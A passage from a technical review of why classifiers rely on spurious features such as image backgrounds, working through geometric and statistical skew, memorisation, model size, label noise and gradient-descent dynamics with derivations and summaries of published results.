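The algebra is the same for other core values. Suppose that the hardest majority examples have the core value $ay$ and the hardest minority examples have $by$, with $b>a$. As long as $B^2>a(b-a)/2$, both constraints hold with equality, and the solution is

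$$w_c=\frac{2}{a+b},\qquad Bw_s=\frac{b-a}{a+b}=\frac{1-k}{1+k},\qquad k=\frac ab.$$

The spurious contribution $Bw_s$ is 0.92 at $k=0.04$ and 0.05 at $k=0.9$. It falls smoothly to zero as $k$ approaches 1, so any geometric skew puts some weight on the background.

That weight doesn't always cause mistakes. On the minority's background, the classifier misclassifies examples whose core value, measured in the direction of the label, is below $(b-a)/2$. These include examples as hard as the hardest majority ones only if $b$ is more than three times $a$, which means $k$ is below one third. With a milder skew, the classifier still uses the background but gets those examples right.

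The norm gap in the table is built in by hand, as it is in Nagarajan and colleagues' two-dimensional illustration. If the table is treated as the full distribution, it breaks their third constraint, because the core value depends on the background within each class. But a training set like this can also come from a distribution that meets all five constraints. Suppose the core value is $4y$ in 99% of images and $y$ in the other 1%, the hard images, whatever the background. A thousand majority images, half from each class, will almost certainly include hard ones from both classes, while ten minority images will include none about 90% of the time. When they include none, the max-margin classifier is again $(0.4,0.3)$, since the easy majority images have margins of 2.2 and don't affect it.

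In this version, the classifier gets only 1% of new minority images wrong, far fewer than on Waterbirds. With a single core feature, an image can be hard in only one way. Real images have thousands of features, so a new minority image can differ from the few in the training set in many more ways, especially if the classifier has memorised those few through noise.

A large model isn't necessary either, since the one in the example has two weights and is trained on about a thousand images. Puli and colleagues likewise prove that a max-margin linear classifier with fewer parameters than training examples can depend more on the shortcut than on a perfectly predictive core feature.

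### Measuring how the norm grows

The minimum norm needed to fit a training set can't fall when an example is added, because each example adds a constraint. Experiments are needed only to measure how fast the norm rises and whether it is still rising once the set is as large as the minority group.

For MNIST, Nagarajan and colleagues used 50,000 random features per image and at most 6,400 training images. They found that the max-margin norm on these core features grew with the number of images. On the same representation, the classifier's test accuracy fell as the majority's share rose. They set the spurious coordinate to $\pm100$, about a tenth of the length of the core feature vector, so its size alone didn't make it dominate.

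They repeated both measurements on CIFAR10. They used only two of its ten classes, because random features did badly even on ordinary test images when each of the two labels combined five classes. Again, the norm grew with the size of the training set, and accuracy under a reversed correlation fell as the spurious correlation in training became stronger. They also report that the norm grew with training set size on a small tabular dataset about obesity.

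A deep network has no single max-margin norm that is easy to compute, so for neural networks they instead measured how far the weights had moved from their starting values by the time the network fitted the data. For a fully connected network on MNIST, this distance grew with the size of the training set. For a ResNet on CIFAR10 trained with Adam and a decaying learning rate, the distance levelled off with larger training sets, which they attributed to the decay. For the same ResNet trained with plain stochastic gradient descent at a fixed rate, it kept growing, although some of those runs stalled at 99% training accuracy. The evidence for the ResNet is therefore weaker than for the linear classifiers.

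In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained five-layer networks on MNIST until the networks classified 99% of the training images with a margin of at least 10. The distance between the trained weights and their starting values grew at least as fast as $m^{0.4}$, where $m$ is the number of training images. Earlier work on kernel methods had attributed this kind of growth to wrong labels, but Nagarajan and Kolter added none.

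We can use this rate to roughly estimate $k$. If the max-margin norm on the core features also grew as $m^{0.4}$, then $k$ would be the minority's share of the training set raised to the power 0.4. The last two columns give the lower bound on the spurious weight for $B=1$ and large norms.

| Minority share | $k$ | Published bound, $1-2\sqrt k$ | Bound from the proof, $1-2k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.30 | none | 0.40 |
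| 1% | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 0.1% | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

The 5% row matches the minority share in Waterbirds. The published bound gives no information at that share, so it can't by itself explain the failure on Waterbirds, but the bound from the proof still implies a substantial weight on the background. This estimate is only an illustration, because the distance a network's weights move isn't a max-margin norm and Waterbirds is a different dataset from MNIST.

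### Why should the norm grow?

Nagarajan and colleagues say they take the growth as given rather than explain it. They suspect it occurs because a larger sample contains rarer and harder examples.

A theorem supports the growth of the norm in one setting. *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers* (Montanari, Ruan and colleagues, 2019) studies $n$ examples with $p$ independent Gaussian features each, where the label is random with probabilities that depend on one direction in the feature space. It calculates the largest achievable margin, measured as a distance, as a function of $p/n$ in the limit where $n$ and $p$ are both large. If $p$ stays fixed and $n$ increases, the margin shrinks until the data stop being separable, and the norm, which is one over this margin, grows without bound.

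When the number of features $p$ far exceeds the number of examples $n$, the margin is close to $\sqrt{p/n}$, so the norm grows like $\sqrt n$. For a 5% minority, this would make $k$ about $\sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.22$, close to the estimate in the table.

The norm grows as the square root of the number of examples because random vectors in a space with very many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Fitting one example therefore does almost nothing to fit the others. Each new example needs its own addition to the weights, which raises the squared norm by the same amount each time. This happens even if no example is harder than the rest, so the guess about rare, hard examples may be only part of the explanation.

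However, the labels in this model are noisy, so the core features aren't fully predictive and the first constraint fails. If some classifier gave every possible example a margin above some positive minimum, the norm couldn't grow without limit.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates that case with an easy task that has a single core feature. The feature is uniformly distributed between $\gamma=0.1$ and a larger constant $c$ for positive examples, and between $-c$ and $-\gamma$ for negative examples. When the minority has few examples, the closest one is much farther than 0.1 from the boundary. As the sample grows, this distance falls to 0.1 and stays there.

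If $c=1$, for instance, the smallest of five core values drawn from this range is 0.25 on average, and the smallest of a hundred is 0.109. With a large majority whose smallest core value is 0.1, these give a $k$ of 0.4 for five minority examples and 0.92 for a hundred. The skew here depends on the number of minority examples, not their share of the training set, so collecting a hundred of them removes most of it even if the majority has a million.

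So the premise seems to hold for small minorities and for data with many dimensions, which covers most of the benchmarks. It may not hold for a minority that is a small share of the data but still has many examples. Whether CelebA's 1,387 blond men are enough to reach the flat part of such a curve depends on how varied the core features are.

### Failures of image networks

Nagarajan and colleagues also use the geometric argument to interpret failures of ResNets. In one task, they drew four thin lines through the middle of each CIFAR10 photograph, with a vertical line in each of the three colour channels and a horizontal line in the first. Each line had one of two brightness levels, giving 16 possible patterns, and they assigned a different pattern to each of the ten classes. During training, half of the images in a class carried that class's pattern, and the other half carried one of the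 other nine at random. The network's accuracy fell by roughly 10% or more when the correlation no longer held at test time, even though the photographs were as informative as before.

They suggest that a ResNet needs a larger norm to fit more of CIFAR10, so it keeps its norm smaller by relying partly on the lines. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't isolate it, because they trained the network by gradient descent on groups of unequal size, and the imbalance in the loss could have caused some of the drop.

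A task of classifying cats and dogs shows that the argument applies when colour has no correlation with the label. Each picture appeared only in the green and blue channels. A bluish image had 95% of the original brightness in the blue channel and 5% in the green one, and a greenish image had the reverse. Cats and dogs were equally likely to be bluish, and only about 18 of the 18,000 training images (0.1%) were greenish. A ResNet's accuracy dropped by about 20% or more when all the test images were greenish.

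The sum of the two channels is the original picture, whatever the tint, so it is a core feature. Subtracting green from blue gives 0.9 times the original picture for a bluish image and $-0.9$ times the original picture for a greenish one. Weights that distinguish cats from dogs in the original pictures will therefore also work on the difference for nearly all the training images, but give the wrong answer for the greenish few. Their output on the difference is a spurious feature in the theorem's sense, with the bluish images as the majority and the greenish images as the minority.

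The failure shrank when the greenish share rose to 10%. Nagarajan and colleagues note that the minority must be much smaller for the classifier to fail on this task than on tasks where colour correlates directly with the label. They argue that the spurious feature is fainter here, because telling cats from dogs is harder than telling one colour from another. This fits the role of $B$ in the theorem, where a fainter feature requires a smaller $k$ before the shortcut helps.

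About 18 greenish pictures contribute only a tiny share of the loss, so this experiment also mixes the two skews. In a related experiment with MNIST digits, the training images had most of their brightness in one channel, and the test images had all of it in the other. Networks trained on these images lost accuracy on the test images. Control networks, trained on images with brightness split equally between the channels, lost much less accuracy on the same test.

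The clearest control comes from a version of the camera glitch that the fifth constraint excludes. Every CIFAR10 image had a line in its third colour channel, regardless of class, and the line became brighter at test time. A ResNet's accuracy fell by about 27% or more. When the researchers removed the photograph from that channel during training and left only the line, brightening the line did not reduce accuracy. The network had evidently placed weights on the third channel to use the very faint copy of the photograph there, and the brighter line then disrupted its output through those weights. The result supports the geometric explanation of how such weights arise, but the task has no minority group, so it can't test whether a small minority is easier to fit than the whole training set.

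### Unequal groups and unequal norms

Geometric skew is a gap between two norms, neither of which depends on how often an example appears. The usual cause is an imbalance in group sizes, since a smaller sample tends to need a smaller norm to fit. The dataset paper *Spawrious* (2023) describes this cause rather than the skew itself when it explains geometric skew as an imbalance between groups of data points that induces a spurious correlation.

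The solution in the worked example is $(0.4,0.3)$ whether the training set has a thousand majority points for each minority point or equal numbers of both, because duplicate points add no new constraints. The original four points have no geometric skew, however unequal the group sizes are.

A new minority example, such as a photograph of an unusual waterbird on land, can raise $\|w_{\min}\|$ and move $k$ towards 1. Discarding majority examples can also raise $k$, if they include the hardest ones and $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ falls. Duplicating minority photographs changes neither norm, so it can make the two groups equally large while leaving the max-margin classifier's weight on the background exactly the same.

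## Memorisation, noise and model size

A small group can be easy to fit even when none of its images is easy to classify. Every photograph has details that no other photograph shares, such as the exact arrangement of the leaves behind a bird. A classifier with enough features can put weights on those details to classify that training image correctly without changing its output on the others. Memorising an example means fitting it through noise in the input that doesn't help classify any other example.

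Sagawa and colleagues made this idea precise in their 2020 paper on overparameterisation. Suppose each example has $N$ noise features, which form a random vector $\epsilon_i$ of squared length $\sigma^2$. Adding $c\,y_i\epsilon_i/\sigma^2$ to the weights raises the margin of example $i$ by $c$ and the squared norm by $c^2/\sigma^2$. When $N$ is large, the other margins change by only about $c/\sqrt N$, and the squared norm grows in proportion to the number of memorised examples. Formally, a classifier has memorised an example if the coefficient on its noise vector exceeds a fixed threshold.

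Trained networks show signs of memorising minority examples. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) scored each image by estimating how much the predicted probability of its correct label would fall if the image were missing from the training set. On Waterbirds, the scores were higher for the minority groups. A rare image with useful features could also score high, so the score doesn't measure only the fitting of noise. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), ERM classifiers often had perfect training accuracy on minority groups, but in several cases their worst-group accuracy on new data was below 10%. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) attributes this kind of gap to a small portion of a network's neurons that memorise the minority examples.

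### Counting the examples to memorise

The theorem of Sagawa and colleagues compares how many examples two rules have to memorise. The core feature scatters around the label with variance $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2$, and the spurious feature scatters around the spurious attribute with a much smaller variance. A rule based on the spurious feature fits the majority and has to memorise only the $n_{\min}$ minority examples. A rule based on the core feature has to memorise every example whose core value is misleading or too weak, and these are a constant fraction of all $n$ examples. With enough noise features, the best rules of each kind satisfy

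$$\|w_{\text{spurious rule}}\|^2\le c_1+c_2\,\frac{n_{\min}}{\sigma^2},\qquad \|w_{\text{core rule}}\|^2\ge c_3\,\frac{n}{\sigma^2}$$

for some positive constants. If the minority is a small enough share of the data, the spurious rule has the smaller norm.

The full proof also covers classifiers that mix the two features. It shows that, with high probability, the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3, which is worse than random guessing. The proof requires that at most one example in 2,001 belong to the minority and that there be at least 100 minority examples, so the training set needs more than 200,000 examples. It also requires a core variance of at least 1, a nearly noiseless spurious feature, and noise vectors short enough that memorising an example takes fairly large weights.

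This agrees closely with the norm argument. If we count the noise features among the core features, fitting the minority requires a norm of order $\sqrt{n_{\min}}$ and fitting the whole training set requires one of order $\sqrt n$. The ratio $k$ is then of order $\sqrt{n_{\min}/n}$, or about 0.02 at the theorem's minority share, ignoring constants.

But the task isn't easy by Nagarajan and colleagues' definition, because the core feature is noisy and even the best predictor on the training distribution would use the background. To separate this effect from memorisation, Sagawa and colleagues also analysed a model without noise features, trained on a reweighted loss that gives every group the same total weight. In the limit of infinite data, its worst-group error is below 1/4 at the same minority share. So the core feature is informative enough for a much lower worst-group error, but the max-margin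 classifier uses it too little.

Their simulations support this account. With 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at around 55%. When the researchers replaced the spurious features with pure noise, or made the groups the same size, a large model did best.

### Do larger models do worse?

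If memorising lets a classifier keep using the background, a model too small to memorise should do better on the minority. Sagawa and colleagues found this on two image datasets. On CelebA, the narrowest version of a small ResNet had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, and wide versions that fitted the training set perfectly had errors above 60%. On Waterbirds, a linear classifier on 90 random features had a worst-group test error of 26.6%, compared with 42.4% for the best classifier with zero training error.

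All of these models used the reweighted loss, although the results are often taken to mean that larger models are worse for minorities in general. With plain ERM, the worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds at every size. Larger models therefore lost the benefit of reweighting. A small model can't fit every example, so the weights determine which mistakes it makes, whereas a large model can fit them all.

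Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, studied plain ERM in more detail, using several families of image networks and BERT. Larger models never did clearly worse on the worst group. Among pretrained networks, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, and ResNet-152 reduced the worst-group error on Waterbirds by about 18% compared with ResNet-18. Size made little difference on CelebA or when training started from random weights. The gains may therefore come from better pretrained features rather than the extra parameters. Features that represent birds more consistently could allow a classifier with a smaller norm to fit the whole training set without using the background.

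In theory, the effect of model size on minority error depends on the model. Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, analysed regression on random features and found that adding features never increased the minority's error. However, an ordinary linear model did get worse for the minority when the signal was strong. In classification, more features helped or hurt depending on the angle between the two groups' true coefficient vectors. The groups in this theory have identical input distributions, so they can't be distinguished by background, and the results have little bearing on shortcuts.

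Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 much larger pretrained models that classify an image by matching it to text descriptions. In 26 comparisons where only the size of the image network differed, the larger network scored 2.6 points higher on average on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. Its worst-group accuracy was on average 0.6 points lower on CelebA and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object correlate with the type of car. The UrbanCars comparisons split almost evenly between gains and losses, so the average doesn't show a consistent harm.

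Across all the models, more pretraining data was associated with higher worst-group accuracy on both datasets. The study suggests that model size alone doesn't prevent shortcuts. It doesn't test the memorisation account, because none of the models were trained on CelebA or UrbanCars, so they couldn't have memorised minority examples from those training sets.

### A perfect core feature and fewer parameters than examples

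Puli and colleagues removed two possible causes, a noisy core feature and overparameterisation. Their core feature always equalled the label, and their linear model had 300 weights for 1,000 training examples. The spurious feature was $\pm10$ and agreed with the label in 90% of examples. The other 298 features were independent standard Gaussian noise. After training, the model classified about 90% of new majority examples correctly but only about 30% of new minority examples. The failure persisted after 50,000 passes through the data, when the training loss was around $10^{-9}$.

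They also proved that the max-margin classifier can fail in this way. For large enough $n$, with $n_{\min}<n/10$, their theorem requires

$$d\ge C_1\,n_{\min}\log(3n),\qquad B>C_2\sqrt{d/n_{\min}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. Then, with probability at least $1-1/(3n)$, the max-margin classifier satisfies $Bw_s>w_c$. The margins of new minority examples are centred on $w_c-Bw_s$, which is negative, so fewer than half of them are classified correctly.

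The proof uses the noise vectors of the minority examples. Suppose the weights on the noise features are $\frac1d\sum y_i\epsilon_i$, summed over the minority. Each minority margin rises by about 1, because $\|\epsilon_i\|^2$ is about $d$. The majority margins change by random amounts of typical size $\sqrt{n_{\min}/d}$, which is also the norm of these weights. When $d$ is large enough compared with $n_{\min}\log n$, even the largest of these changes is small. The classifier can then fit the majority with the spurious feature and the minority with noise, while keeping its total norm small.

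This is a case of geometric skew, as long as we count the noise among the core features. The task then meets all five constraints of Nagarajan and colleagues. The minority costs a norm of about $\sqrt{n_{\min}/d}$ when $d$ is much larger than $n_{\min}$. The core feature alone can fit all the examples at a norm of 1. If the noise can't separate the whole training set by itself, no cheaper rule without the spurious feature exists, because any weights on the noise leave at least one example whose margin doesn't rise. Random noise can separate randomly labelled examples only up to about $2d$ of them, so for larger training sets

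$$k\approx\sqrt{n_{\min}/d}.$$

The theorem's condition on $d$ makes this ratio small.

The formula also shows that overparameterisation lowers $k$ only slightly. With a 5% minority and half as many noise features as examples, $k$ is already about 0.3. With far more features than examples, noise can help to fit the majority too, and $k$ levels off near $\sqrt{0.05}\approx0.22$.

The experiment is less clear evidence for the theorem. It has about 100 minority examples, so $\sqrt{n_{\min}/d}$ is about 0.58, a mild skew. The theorem's condition would require about $800\,C_1$ features, and the experiment has only 300. We can estimate its max-margin classifier with the Gaussian comparison technique that Montanari and colleagues used for margins. In large samples, noise weights of norm $r$ can add at least $a$ to every majority margin and $b$ to every minority margin when

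$$n_{\text{maj}}\,\mathbb E\big[(a+rZ)_+^2\big]+n_{\min}\,\mathbb E\big[(b+rZ)_+^2\big]\le d\,r^2,$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable, $d$ counts only the noise features and $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The required additions are $a=1-w_c-Bw_s$ and $b=1-w_c+Bw_s$. Minimising the total norm for the experiment's sizes gives $w_c\approx0.99$ and $Bw_s\approx0.09$. That classifier would get nearly every new example right in both groups.

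So the trained model was probably still far from the max-margin classifier, despite its tiny loss. Its failure seems to come from slow gradient descent rather than the geometry of the data. The theorem's mechanism does appear at similar sizes, though. With 50 minority examples and 500 noise features, a model still has only half as many weights as training examples, but the same calculation gives $w_c\approx0.56$ and $Bw_s\approx0.80$, and the model would misclassify about 70% of new minority examples.

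Bayat and colleagues tested the role of noise by training on similar data with and without it. In both cases the model first learned the background, which was enough for the majority. Without noise features, the model could fit the minority only by using the core feature, and it eventually did. With noise features, it memorised the minority and kept using the background. They also state a theorem to this effect, but its printed condition on the number of noise features, $d\gg\log n$, looks too weak. A classifier that follows the background has to fit the whole minority through noise, which it can't do if there are far fewer noise features than minority examples.

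Memorisation doesn't always cause failure. In a regression example by Bayat and colleagues, the model used weak noise features to fit random errors in the targets and still learned the true function. When the noise features were ten times stronger, the model learned the function only partly and used the noise features to fit the rest.

### Wrong labels

Label noise also adds to the number of examples a classifier has to memorise, whichever rule it uses. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, use this to explain why label noise can increase reliance on the background. Suppose that the core feature always predicts the true label, the background agrees with it in 95% of 1,000 examples, and labelling errors are equally common in every group. A classifier using the core feature has to memorise every mislabelled example. One using the background has to memorise the mislabelled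 majority examples and the correctly labelled minority ones, but not the mislabelled minority examples, because their wrong labels happen to match the background.

| Wrong labels | Core rule memorises | Background rule memorises | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 10% | 100 | 140 | 40 |
| 25% | 250 | 275 | 25 |
| 50% | 500 | 500 | 0 |

In general, the difference is $n(1-\rho)(1-2\eta)$, where $\rho$ is the majority's share and $\eta$ is the share of wrong labels. The background rule has the smaller norm if its saving on the features themselves exceeds the cost of these extra memorised examples:

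$$\|w_{\text{core part}}\|^2-\|w_{\text{background part}}\|^2\;\ge\;C\,n(1-\rho)(1-2\eta),$$

where $C$ is the average cost of memorising an example. More label noise makes the right side smaller, so a smaller saving is enough.

This is the norm argument with an extra term for wrong labels, but it predicts a different effect of more data. If the norm needed to use the core features stays fixed, a larger training set favours the core rule, because a classifier using the background rule must memorise more minority examples. The geometric skew argument assumes that this norm grows with the training set. The theorem also compares only two extreme rules, while the max-margin classifier can mix them.

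In a simulation with 1,000 examples, a 1% minority and 3,000 noise features, ERM was almost perfect on new minority examples when the labels were correct. A rare minority and many noise features were therefore not enough to cause failure. Adding wrong labels raised the minority's error much more than the majority's, and more data reduced the error for both groups.

Qiao and Low also added 10% label noise to real training sets. With the four groups as separate training environments, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 61.4% on Waterbirds and from 88.1% to 63.1% on CelebA. These drops fit the theory but don't establish the cause, since wrong labels can harm a classifier in other ways. Methods that resisted label noise on a synthetic dataset had no consistent advantage on the real ones. Qiao and Low suggest that pretrained networks need too few training steps to memorise much, and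 that the core feature may not be much harder to learn than the spurious one. In CelebA, for instance, gender may be harder to recognise than hair colour.

### Small norms in regression

A preference for small weights can make a model rely on a spurious feature even without a minority to memorise. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) studied linear regression in which the target depends only on the core features and random noise. With more examples than features and no regularisation, least squares recovers the true coefficients on average, so the expected weight on the spurious features is zero. Ridge regularisation, which adds $\lambda\|w\|^2$ to the average squared error, makes this expected weight nonzero.

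Two features are enough to see why. Let both have variance 1 and correlation $\alpha$, and let the target equal the core feature. With unlimited data, the ridge solution is

$$w_c=\frac{1+\lambda-\alpha^2}{(1+\lambda)^2-\alpha^2},\qquad w_s=\frac{\alpha\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^2-\alpha^2}.$$

At $\alpha=0.9$, the spurious weight is 0 for $\lambda=0$, about 0.23 for $\lambda=0.1$ and 0.07 for $\lambda=10$. A moderate penalty spreads weight across the correlated features, while a very large one shrinks both weights towards zero. Bombari and Mondelli prove a high-dimensional version of this pattern. They also show that, under certain conditions, the penalty with the lowest ordinary test error lies in the range where reliance on the spurious features still rises with the penalty.

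Overparameterisation acts like a ridge penalty. When the number of random nonlinear features grows faster than the number of examples, the model's predictions approach those of ridge regression on the original inputs. The equivalent penalty is positive even if the training objective has none, and its size depends on the nonlinearity. In one simulation, the penalty was about 0.05 for a standard nonlinearity, which left a clear spurious correlation in the predictions. With a nearly linear function, the penalty was about 0.005 and the correlation almost disappeared.

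These results agree with the norm argument about the effect of a preference for small weights, but differ on where that preference comes from. Ordinary least squares with more examples than features has a single solution, so a preference for small norms can't change the result. On separable data, gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches a small-norm solution even without a penalty or extra parameters.

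### When every separating classifier fails

All of these accounts assume that training prefers a small norm. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove a result that doesn't need this assumption. Their learner gets examples from two environments, such as two hospitals, and knows which example came from which. The inputs in an environment are

$$x=y\,\mu_c+y\,\theta\,\mu_s+\text{noise},$$

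where $\mu_c$ is the core direction, $\mu_s$ is the spurious one, and $\theta$ sets the direction and strength of the spurious correlation. It equals 1 in the first environment and is different in the second. The robust error is the highest error for any $\theta$ between $-1$ and 1.

The theorem covers any learning rule that separates the training data with a chosen positive margin, relative to the weight norm and the length of the inputs, including rules that don't minimise the norm. For some signal strengths and a large enough number of features, every such rule has a robust error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 99%. The core direction can itself separate the data, so a good classifier exists, but no such rule can reliably distinguish it from the bad ones.

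The reason is again that noise vectors are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. Information about the core direction comes only from the training examples, so the useful part of the classifier is a weighted sum of them, $\sum_i\beta_i y_i x_i$. To fit an example with a sufficient margin, the sum must include enough of that example's noise vector, and this also adds the example's spurious component. If the first environment is much larger, or the spurious signal is sufficiently stronger than the core signal, the sum points at least as far along $\mu_s$ as along $\mu_c$. If the correlation is then reversed, the classifier is wrong at least half the time.

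This is a stronger obstacle than geometric skew, since choosing a different separating classifier doesn't avoid it. But the theorem only shows that such settings exist. It also assumes that the core and spurious directions are random and that the learner has no prior knowledge of them, while a pretrained network's features already contain such knowledge.

Wald and colleagues also give a method that works in the same setting because it doesn't have to fit every example. It first trains one classifier per environment on half the data. It then combines the classifiers using two coefficients, which are too few to memorise hundreds of examples. It fits these coefficients on the other half of the data and requires the average score of positive examples to be the same in both environments.

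They tested the idea on Waterbirds with a penalty on the difference in false-negative rates between the two backgrounds. With an ordinary linear classifier, the penalty reduced this difference when the model was small but stopped working at about 1,000 features, when the model began to fit the training set perfectly. With the two-stage method, the penalty reduced the difference by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

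## Statistical skew: gradient descent unlearns the shortcut slowly

The max-margin classifier on the four points ignores the background, but gradient descent only reaches that classifier in the limit of infinite training. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 2,048 examples of this kind, with $B=1$ and the logistic loss, and tracked the background's share of the weight norm, $w_s/\sqrt{w_c^2+w_s^2}$. This share should have gone to zero, but it seemed to level off, at a higher value when the majority was larger.

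They attribute this to statistical skew, the imbalance in how much weight the groups have in the training loss. If a share $p$ of the examples belongs to the majority, the majority has weight $p$ in the average loss and the minority has weight $1-p$. Duplicates count toward these weights, although they don't affect the max-margin classifier.

The damage starts with the first step. When all the weights are zero, every example has the same loss and pushes equally hard, so the step is proportional to the average of $y\,x$ over the training set. On the four points, the core coordinate of this average is 1 and the spurious coordinate is

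$$pB-(1-p)B=(2p-1)B.$$

With equal groups, the examples' contributions to the gradient on the background weight cancel. With $p=0.95$ and $B=1$, the first step gives the background 0.9 times as much weight as the bird. Later steps would have to correct this ratio, but an example's contribution to the gradient shrinks like $e^{-m}$ as its margin $m$ grows, so the steps are tiny by the time the classifier fits the training set.

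### An exact solution for the four points

For the exponential loss and $B=1$, one can solve the training dynamics exactly. Suppose the weights start at zero and move continuously down the gradient, which approximates gradient descent with very small steps. The time $t$ is then the step size multiplied by the number of steps. The loss is

$$L=p\,e^{-(w_c+w_s)}+(1-p)\,e^{-(w_c-w_s)}.$$

The two exponents contain the majority margin $m_+=w_c+w_s$ and the minority margin $m_-=w_c-w_s$. Adding and subtracting the equations for the two weights gives a separate equation for each margin:

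$$\frac{dm_+}{dt}=2p\,e^{-m_+},\qquad \frac{dm_-}{dt}=2(1-p)\,e^{-m_-}$$

Each has a simple solution, $m_+=\ln(1+2pt)$ and $m_-=\ln(1+2(1-p)t)$. The weights are half the difference and half the sum of the margins:

$$w_s=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+2pt}{1+2(1-p)t},\qquad w_c=\tfrac12\ln\big[(1+2pt)(1+2(1-p)t)\big]$$

For $p=0.9$, these formulas give:

| Time $t$ | Core weight $w_c$ | Spurious weight $w_s$ | Ratio $w_s/w_c$ |
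|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

The spurious weight rises towards $\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 1.10 here, and has covered 84% of the distance by $t=10$. It never falls, so the classifier "unlearns" the background only in the sense that the core weight keeps growing and the spurious weight matters relatively less.

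The speeds of the two weights explain this. Differentiating $w_s$ gives

$$\frac{dw_s}{dt}=\frac{2p-1}{(1+2pt)(1+2(1-p)t)},$$

which starts at $2p-1$ and later falls like $1/t^2$. The speed of the core weight falls only like $1/t$, so the core weight grows without limit, but logarithmically. For large $t$ the ratio is therefore about $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\big/(2\ln t)$, and halving it takes the square of the training time. To bring it down to 0.01 for $p=0.9$, training would have to continue until $t$ was about $10^{48}$.

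This is hard to see from the loss, which starts at 1 and is about $1/t$ late in training. At $t=1{,}000{,}000$ the loss is about a millionth of its initial value, but the ratio is still 0.08. By then each group contributes half of the loss, because the minority examples have smaller margins and their larger individual losses make up for their small number. The imbalance in the gradient has almost vanished, but the weight it put on the background remains.

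More imbalance makes the ratio larger at any given time. At $t=1{,}000$, it is 0.08 for $p=0.75$ and 0.43 for $p=0.99$. The logistic loss behaves similarly. Its majority margin satisfies $m_++e^{m_+}=1+2pt$, and its minority margin satisfies the same equation with $1-p$ in place of $p$. For $p=0.9$, the ratio is 0.56 at $t=10$ and 0.17 at $t=1{,}000$. With Nagarajan and colleagues' learning rate of 0.001, reaching $t=1{,}000$ takes a million steps, which is probably why the curves looked flat.

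### The general rate

Nagarajan and colleagues prove a similar result for any task that meets their five constraints. They assume that the core features have exactly the same distribution in the majority and minority training examples. There is then no geometric skew, so the max-margin classifier ignores the background. For a linear classifier without an intercept, trained from zero by continuous-time gradient descent on the exponential loss, they show that

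$$\Omega\!\left(\frac{\ln\frac{c+p}{c+\sqrt{p(1-p)}}}{M\ln(t+1)}\right)\;\le\;\frac{w_s(t)\,B}{|w_c(t)\cdot x_c|}\;\le\;O\!\left(\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\ln(t+1)}\right)$$

for every training example once $t$ is large enough. The middle expression compares the output that comes from the spurious feature with the output that comes from the core features. $\Omega$ and $O$ mean "at least" and "at most" up to a constant factor. $M$ is the largest margin that the max-margin classifier gives any training example, and $c=2(2M-1)/B^2$. Both bounds are zero when $p=\tfrac12$. For larger $p$, both shrink like $1/\ln t$, with a factor in front that increases with $p$.

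The proof follows the spurious weight, whose speed is

$$\frac{dw_s}{dt}=B\;\mathbb E\big[e^{-y\,w_c\cdot x_c}\big]\,\Big(p\,e^{-Bw_s}-(1-p)\,e^{Bw_s}\Big).$$

The last bracket is the majority's push on the spurious weight minus the minority's. It is positive until $Bw_s$ reaches $\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where the two pushes balance, so if $w_s$ starts at zero, $Bw_s$ cannot exceed this value. The output from the core features grows in proportion to $\ln t$, and dividing the limit on $Bw_s$ by this output gives the upper bound. The lower bound depends on the expectation in front of the bracket, which shrinks as the classifier fits the data, but slowly enough that the spurious weight first reaches some minimum size.

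Soudry and colleagues had already proved that gradient descent approaches the max-margin direction only logarithmically, whatever the data, so the $1/\ln t$ rate isn't specific to spurious correlations. The factor that depends on $p$ explains why a stronger correlation leaves the classifier more reliant on the background, which their general bound does not explain.

*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* supports the view that shrinking gradients cause the slowness. With a fixed step size, $1/\ln t$ is the best possible rate. For linear models with the exponential loss, increasing the step size to offset the shrinking gradients improves the rate to $\ln t/\sqrt t$. Ignoring constants, the improvement at $t=1{,}000{,}000$ is from 0.072 to 0.014.

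### Reliance without error

The four-point example is also hard to reconcile with the claim that statistical skew makes classifiers fail. With $B=1$, the minority margin is $\ln(1+2(1-p)t)$, which is positive for all $t > 0$. The classifier therefore gets all four points right as soon as training starts, and its worst-group error is zero. The error stays at zero if the correlation is reversed at test time, because the reversal only changes how often each of the four points appears.

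This reliance causes mistakes only if the values of the spurious feature change. Suppose they are $\pm s$ at test time instead of $\pm1$, for instance because the backgrounds are more vivid. A minority example then has margin $w_c-s\,w_s$, which is negative when $s$ exceeds $w_c/w_s$. For $p=0.9$, this threshold is 2.2 at $t=10$, 5.8 at $t=1{,}000$ and 12.1 at $t=1{,}000{,}000$. The easy-task constraints allow this shift because they restrict the spurious feature to two values only during training.

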